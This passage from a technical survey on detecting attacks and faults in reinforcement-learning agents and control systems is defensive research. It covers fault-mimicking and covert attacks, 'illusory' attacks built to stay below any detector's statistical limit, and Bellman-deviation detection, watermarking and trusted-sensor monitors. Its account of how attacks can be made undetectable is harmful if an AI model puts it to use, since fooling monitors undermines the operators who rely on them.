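In Roy and Dey's simulated example, an attack pushes the two state variables in the direction $(3,2)$ and a fault pushes them in the direction $(2,5)$. A fault of size 1 gives $M=3.05$, and an attack of size 1 gives $M=-2.04$. If both happened at once, the disturbance would be $(5,7)$ and $M$ would be 1.01, so the method would report a fault and miss the attack. Roy and Dey exclude this case by assuming that attacks and faults never coincide. They also assume that the attacker does not falsify the sensor readings.

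The method identified the one fault and one attack it was tested on, after an initial period in which its estimates settled. Both were simulated and pushed in directions built into the method in advance, so the test did not cover unfamiliar types.

The method infers intent from the direction of the disturbance, so it can't distinguish an attack from a fault that acts in exactly the same direction. Roy and Dey call such attacks fault-mimicking. In the lunar lander, for example, an engine could stick because of wear, or an attacker who controlled it could make it stick in the same way. The flight record would be identical in both cases, so an operator would need other evidence, such as network logs or an inspection of the engine.

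A second detector elsewhere in the system can provide some of this evidence. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, consider an attacker who alters messages between a controller and the machine it controls. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and subtracts the effect of that change from the measurements sent back. The controller receives exactly the measurements it would receive without the attack, so a detector there does not detect it.

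Xue and colleagues therefore place another detector at the machine, where it has the true measurements and the commands that actually arrive. It checks whether the controller would have sent those commands in response to those measurements. A fault in the machine disturbs the match between commands and measurements at the controller, which triggers the detector there. The controller still responds to the measurements as usual, so the fault should not trigger the detector at the machine. A covert attack triggers the detector at the machine but not the one at the controller.

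A proof shows that the two detectors can separate faults from these attacks in linear systems, and simulations support the result. An engineer could do a similar check with a frozen policy by running a copy beside the sensors and comparing its choices with the commands that arrive. This would help only if the attacker altered messages in transit. If the attacker deceived the sensor itself, for example with a false position signal, both copies would receive the same false reading and agree.

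A natural change can also hide an attack, so an operator who correctly identifies the change still can't rule out an attack. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) studies classifiers that keep learning as the data changes. An attacker can insert false examples to slow this adaptation, exaggerate it or send it in the wrong direction, even while a real change is under way. A detector that keeps updating its threshold could also adapt to the attacker's data.

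## When a perturbed run cannot be told from a clean one

Some attacks escape detection because the attacker optimised them against a particular detector, as in the detector-aware tests of the second-order gradient score and of Xiong and colleagues' detect-and-denoise defence. A better detector might catch those attacks. Other attacks produce data so similar to clean runs that no detector using the same data could do much better than guessing. Engineers can use the statistical limit on any detector's performance to work out what they have to add to make detection possible again.

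### A limit that applies to every detector

Let $P$ be the distribution of everything the detector receives during a clean run, and $Q$ the same for a perturbed run. However complicated the detector is, it divides all possible records into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. If $A$ is the set that raises an alarm, the FPR per run is $P(A)$ and the TPR per run is $Q(A)$, so

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=Q(A)-P(A)\;\le\;\max_B\,\big|Q(B)-P(B)\big|=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

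The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same record.

Total variation is hard to compute for long trajectories. The KL divergence is easier, because the contributions of successive steps add up, and Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

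$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. A detector with an FPR of 1% then has a TPR of at most 11%.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a sharper inequality. With $\alpha$ for the FPR and $\rho$ for the TPR, it is

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\rho}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

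For the same divergence and FPR, this lowers the maximum TPR to about 4.4%.

The limit depends on the data the detector receives, but not on what it computes from them. Gradients, activations and action probabilities are all functions of the observation, so adding them to a detector that already has the observations cannot raise the limit. A second sensor can raise it, because it adds new data.

The limit also depends on the amount of data. The divergences of independent runs add up, so 100 episodes with 0.02 nats each total 2 nats, and the maximum TPR for a decision based on all of them rises to about 87%. An attack that is nearly invisible in one episode may therefore be easy to detect over many episodes. A 1,000-step episode stays within 0.02 nats only if its steps contribute an average of at most 0.00002 nats each.

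Real detectors usually fall short of the limit because reaching it requires knowing the distributions of both clean and perturbed runs. An engineer who calibrates only on clean runs doesn't know the perturbed distribution.

A small perturbation can produce a large distance between the distributions of clean and perturbed runs. In an environment without randomness, a reading that is wrong only in its last decimal place may be physically impossible after the previous reading and action, in which case the total variation distance is 1. A large falsification can leave the distance at zero if clean runs produce the same whole sequences just as often.

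### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues define attacks by this distance instead of by the size of the perturbation. They compare the distribution of the agent's observations and actions in clean runs with the distribution under attack. A bounded illusory attack, which they call $\epsilon$-illusory, does as much damage as possible while keeping the KL divergence between the two at or below $\epsilon$. A perfect illusory attack has a divergence of zero but still changes what the agent observes.

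A one-step example shows how a false observation can be hard to detect from a single report. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent observes the state and picks an action. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but also makes state 1 appear in two thirds of the reports instead of one third. A detector that raises an alarm at every report of state 1 has a TPR of 2/3 and an FPR of 1/3. No detector can achieve a larger gap between the two rates from a single report, because 1/3 is the total variation distance between the clean and perturbed report distributions. Over many episodes, however, the changed frequencies become obvious.

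If the attacker instead misreports state 1 every time and state 2 half the time, the reports keep their normal frequencies of 1/3 and 2/3, so the attack cannot be detected from the reports, however many there are. The agent is wrong about the state two thirds of the time, and its expected reward is 1/6. This is slightly less damage than the attacker could do without avoiding detection.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested such attacks on frozen PPO agents in four simulated control tasks. The detector was PEDM with a CUSUM rule, tuned to flag 3% of clean episodes. The table gives the agent's average reward, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. The ordinary attack has the same limit on perturbation size as the bounded illusory attack, but the perfect illusory attack could make larger changes.

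| Task | Clean | Ordinary attack | Bounded illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The detector flagged almost every episode under the ordinary attack, but it flagged illusory attacks about as often as clean runs. These attacks usually did less damage, and in Hopper the perfect illusory attack left the agent with 71% of its reward.

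In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the 1,000 attacked episodes. If it had flagged them at the same rate as clean episodes, it would have flagged about 30. The attacked observations must therefore have been more predictable than clean ones, so the bounded attack is detectable there in principle. A two-sided rule, like the second CUSUM that Kazari and colleagues use to catch agents that behave too predictably, might have detected it.

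A perfect illusory attack eventually has visible consequences in some tasks. A clean CartPole episode lasts 500 steps, but episodes under this attack ended after about 30, when the real pole fell. The early ending shows that something was wrong, but only after the policy has failed. These perfect attacks relied on symmetries in the four tasks and on access to the environment's transition function, so they may not be possible in every task.

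Ten graduate students also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked the ones that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory clip. They marked 34% of the clean videos, 81% of those with the ordinary attack, and 32% of those with the bounded illusory attack. This is weak evidence that people can't detect illusory attacks, because the group was small, the CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and the participants wrongly marked about a third of the clean videos.

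Several standard detectors have also failed to detect more recent attacks on image-based agents, described in work by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, and in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*.

### More damage means faster detection

Few attacks are perfectly undetectable, so the practical question is often how long detection takes. In *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021), Russo and Proutiere studied an attacker who changes the agent's actions after the policy chooses them. The detector receives the true states and the intended actions, but not the altered actions.

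They measure detectability by an information rate $I$. At each step, they take the KL divergence between the next-state distribution under attack and the one that the intended action would normally produce. $I$ is the long-run average of this divergence. If $\bar T$ is the average time between false alarms, then for large $\bar T$ the worst-case average detection delay of any detector is at least about

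$$\frac{\ln\bar T}{I}.$$

CUSUM approaches this limit if it accumulates the exact log-likelihood ratios. With one false alarm every 100,000 steps on average, the minimum delay is about 115 steps for $I=0.1$ and 1,150 steps for $I=0.01$. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold adds 23 steps in the first case and 230 in the second.

The formula agrees fairly well with the earlier CUSUM example, in which a normally distributed score rose by one standard deviation. That rise has an information rate of 0.5 nats, so the formula gives 23 steps, compared with roughly 20 in the example.

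The same example shows why a milder attack can do more harm in total. Halving the rise reduces $I$ to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125, which makes the delay four times as long. If the damage per step is proportional to the rise, it halves, so the total damage before the alarm doubles, provided the episode lasts long enough.

Russo and Proutiere demonstrated the trade-off on an inventory problem, in which an agent orders stock to meet uncertain demand. They compared an attack that kept each altered order close to the intended one with an attack that limited the information rate. The two did similar damage, but the second took roughly three times as long to detect. Keeping an alteration small is therefore a poor way to hide it, because detection depends on how the alteration changes the outcomes. If it produces a state that the intended action could never lead to, that single transition reveals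 the attack.

An operator can use the same theory for defence. For a given loss of average reward, a linear program finds the least detectable attack, so the operator can compare policies by how well an attacker could hide. The program minimises an upper bound on $I$ rather than $I$ itself, so the real worst case may be harder to detect than the result suggests. It also requires the environment's transition probabilities, which are rarely known exactly outside small problems.

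### Bellman deviation detection

In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) ask whether an agent can detect such an attack when it has no model of the environment, only an estimated Q-function $\hat Q$. The attacker has imperfect knowledge and first watches the system to learn how it behaves. It then intercepts the feedback and shows the agent a simulated environment while steering the real one.

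Their detector uses the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent expected from an action and what followed:

$$d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a').$$

It works as follows:

1. Compute $d$ at every step and keep a separate average for each pair of state and action.
2. Ignore pairs with too few visits for a reliable average.
3. Raise an alarm if the largest remaining average, positive or negative, exceeds $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ in size.

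Here $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the error of $\hat Q$ for any state and action. The threshold follows from the formula for $d$, whose first term can be wrong by up to $\bar\epsilon$ and last term by up to $\gamma\bar\epsilon$. Random variation in rewards and transitions averages out, so without an attack the averages settle within the threshold.

Under attack, each average shifts by the difference between the real and simulated environments in expected reward plus discounted future value. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest of these shifts over all pairs the minimum value drift, $\Phi_{\min}$. The agent's own error can hide up to $(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$ of the shift, and what remains must still exceed the threshold. This gives the information-advantage condition:

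$$\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon.$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.5$, so the threshold is 0.95 and the condition requires a drift above 1.9. An action brings no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and a state worth 0 otherwise, so its expected discounted value is 7.2. If the attacker's simulation uses a probability of 0.5, the value is 4.5 and the drift is 2.7. The attacked average then lies between 1.75 and 3.65, always above the threshold. If the simulation uses 0.7 instead, the drift is only 0.9, and the average may stay below the threshold forever.

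If the attack is active for a fraction $\nu$ of the time, the condition becomes $\nu\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon$. With a drift of 2.7, the guarantee holds only if the attack is active more than about 70% of the time.

The condition uses the smallest drift because the agent might visit only the least revealing pairs. So if the attacker has learned the outcome of even one pair exactly, as it could after seeing a deterministic transition once, $\Phi_{\min}$ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The detector may still succeed through other pairs, since it responds to the largest average.

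The detector also misses false outcomes that have the same value as the real ones. If the simulation shows a craft drifting left when it is drifting right, and both positions are equally good, the average does not change. A detector with a model of the transitions could detect the difference.

### How long the agent has to learn

The attacker's estimates improve in proportion to the square root of the time it spends watching, and so does the agent's Q-function with training. To keep its advantage, the agent therefore needs a training time $t_a$ that grows only in proportion to the attacker's learning time $t_b$:

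$$t_a=\Theta\!\left(\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,t_b\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the formula describes how the time grows, up to a constant factor. Rani and Franceschetti conclude that no detector could improve on proportional growth. But their proof assumes this detector's information-advantage condition, so it does not clearly apply to other kinds of detector.

The method was tested on a random walk with 11 positions, where the agent tries to stay near the centre and each move may overshoot or fall short. The agent trained for different lengths of time against attackers with different learning times, with 1,000 trials for each combination. The boundary between frequent and rare detection was close to a straight line, as the theorem predicts.

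However, the test used a discount factor of 0.4, while deep reinforcement learning often uses values near 0.99. The fraction in the formula is about 9 at a discount factor of 0.4, 3,600 at 0.9 and 4 million at 0.99. These figures are rough because the formula's constant is unknown, but an agent that plans far ahead may need far more data than its attacker.

There are further obstacles to using the method with a deep network:

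- The theorem requires many visits to each pair of state and action. The lunar lander's continuous readings almost never repeat exactly, so an engineer would have to group similar states, and the differences within a group would add errors of their own.
- The threshold depends on the largest error of $\hat Q$ anywhere. A deep network has no such known bound, and its errors are often largest in unfamiliar states. A cautious guess would set the threshold too high to detect anything.
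- The guarantee holds only as the number of observations grows without limit. In the example with a drift of 2.7, suppose the average for a pair is exactly zero after 1,000 clean visits. It would then take another 543 visits under attack to raise an alarm.
- The score needs a reward at every step, which a deployed agent may not receive.

Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and deep networks to future work.

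### A signal the attacker cannot see

An engineer can expose a hidden attack by giving the detector information the attacker lacks. In dynamic watermarking, the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. Real measurements respond to this signal, so the detector can identify forged ones that don't, unless the attacker can read the commands with the signal added.

*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains why the watermark must be secret. An attacker who controls a sensor and knows every command can simulate the system using noise drawn from the same distribution as the real noise. The controller cannot tell these simulated measurements from real ones. For the systems it studies, the paper proves that with the watermark, a falsified sensor can add essentially no mean-square distortion without being detected.

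A stronger watermark shortens detection but disturbs the agent more. Take a one-dimensional system whose natural noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker whose forged readings have the right overall spread but no connection to the watermark. With one false alarm per 100,000 steps, Russo and Proutiere's formula gives these minimum delays:

| Standard deviation of the watermark | Information rate (nats per step) | Minimum delay (steps) |
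|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,300 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 245 |
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 18 |

If a watermark is too weak to disturb a lander, the landing will probably end before the watermark exposes the attack. *DynaMark* (2025) addresses this trade-off for industrial machine tools. It trains a second agent to adjust the watermark's strength based on the measurements and the detector's current confidence that an attack is under way. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the idea to controllers that act on camera images.

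These methods suit continuous commands, which can be changed slightly. A lander with four discrete actions can only be perturbed by occasionally firing a different engine. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) describes earlier work on watermarking in environments with finitely many states and actions. That work gives limits on the average time between false alarms and the average detection delay.

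### A sensor the attacker cannot reach

A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't falsify it as well. If two altimeters show 5 and 9 metres, a monitor can't tell which is wrong. With three, it can trust the two that agree, as long as only one is corrupt. To tolerate $q$ corrupt sensors, a monitor needs $2q+1$ sensors in total, all measuring the same quantity.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies the general form of this rule to a common safety design in which a learned policy controls the system and a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the system nears an unsafe state. Previous guarantees for this design assumed that the monitor's measurements were correct or that their errors were random.

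If an attacker can corrupt any $q$ measurement channels, the monitor can keep the system safe without needless interruptions only if the channels left after removing any $2q$ still determine the state. Otherwise, an attacker who falsifies $q$ channels can make a safe state and an unsafe one produce the same measurements, and the monitor can't tell whether those $q$ channels are false or a different $q$ are. No amount of computing power or training data resolves this. Without measurement noise, the condition is also sufficient.

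Al-Eryani's main example is a simulated mobile network with six cells in a ring, whose load must not exceed 1. The monitor reads six channels based on reports from phones, which an attacker can corrupt, and some counters inside the base stations, which the attacker cannot corrupt. With two of these trusted counters, the monitor tolerates one corrupt channel. With three, it tolerates two if the corruption could be anywhere, and all six if it knows that only the phone channels can be corrupt, because the three counters determine the state on their own. For an agent with many sensors, protecting a few well-chosen ones may therefore help more than adding many that an attacker can reach.

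Determining whether the system is safe is often enough, and it takes less information than determining the full state. The network with two trusted counters tolerated one corrupt channel when the safety limit applied to every cell, and three when it applied to the total load.

Encryption prevents changes to a message in transit, but it cannot always replace a trusted sensor. A phone's owner can deliberately cause a poor signal, which the phone can then report accurately.

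If there are too few trusted channels, the monitor can check every state that fits the measurements and hand over control when any of them is too close to the limit. In one simulated attack, a monitor that accepted a single state chosen by the attacker estimated a falling load while the real load reached 52.9. The monitor that checked every possible state kept the load below 0.6, but handed over control at step 13. This protects the system but lets the attacker force a handover whenever it can push the load near the limit.

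These results are for a linear model with known equations. With measurement noise, safety also depends on how often the monitor wrongly excludes the true state. The attack also depends on accurate equations. When the attacker's model had 1% errors, traces of the attack became detectable in 92% of random trials.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Limits on the agent can reduce the damage from attacks that no detector catches. Russo and Proutiere prove that altering an agent's actions can lower its value by at most

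$$\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a,\bar a}\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s,\bar a)\big),$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state. An agent whose permitted actions all have similar effects therefore has less to lose. The bound is loose, however. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front is 180, but no policy can be worth more than 10. The bound is informative only if switching actions changes the next-state distribution by less than about 0.056.

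A limit protects against falsified measurements only if it does not depend on them. A cap on the lander's speed fails if the attacker falsifies the speed reading, but a cap on engine thrust still works if it is built into the engine. The drawback of a thrust cap is that the lander may need full thrust in an emergency.

An engineer can also limit how long the agent acts without a trusted reading. Sun and colleagues point out that a consistent but false sequence of observations becomes detectable as soon as the agent receives one true state. If a lander must check its altitude against a protected radar every 50 steps, an attacker can falsify the altitude for at most 50 steps before the two readings differ. The interval between checks has to be shorter than the time a false altitude takes to cause a crash.
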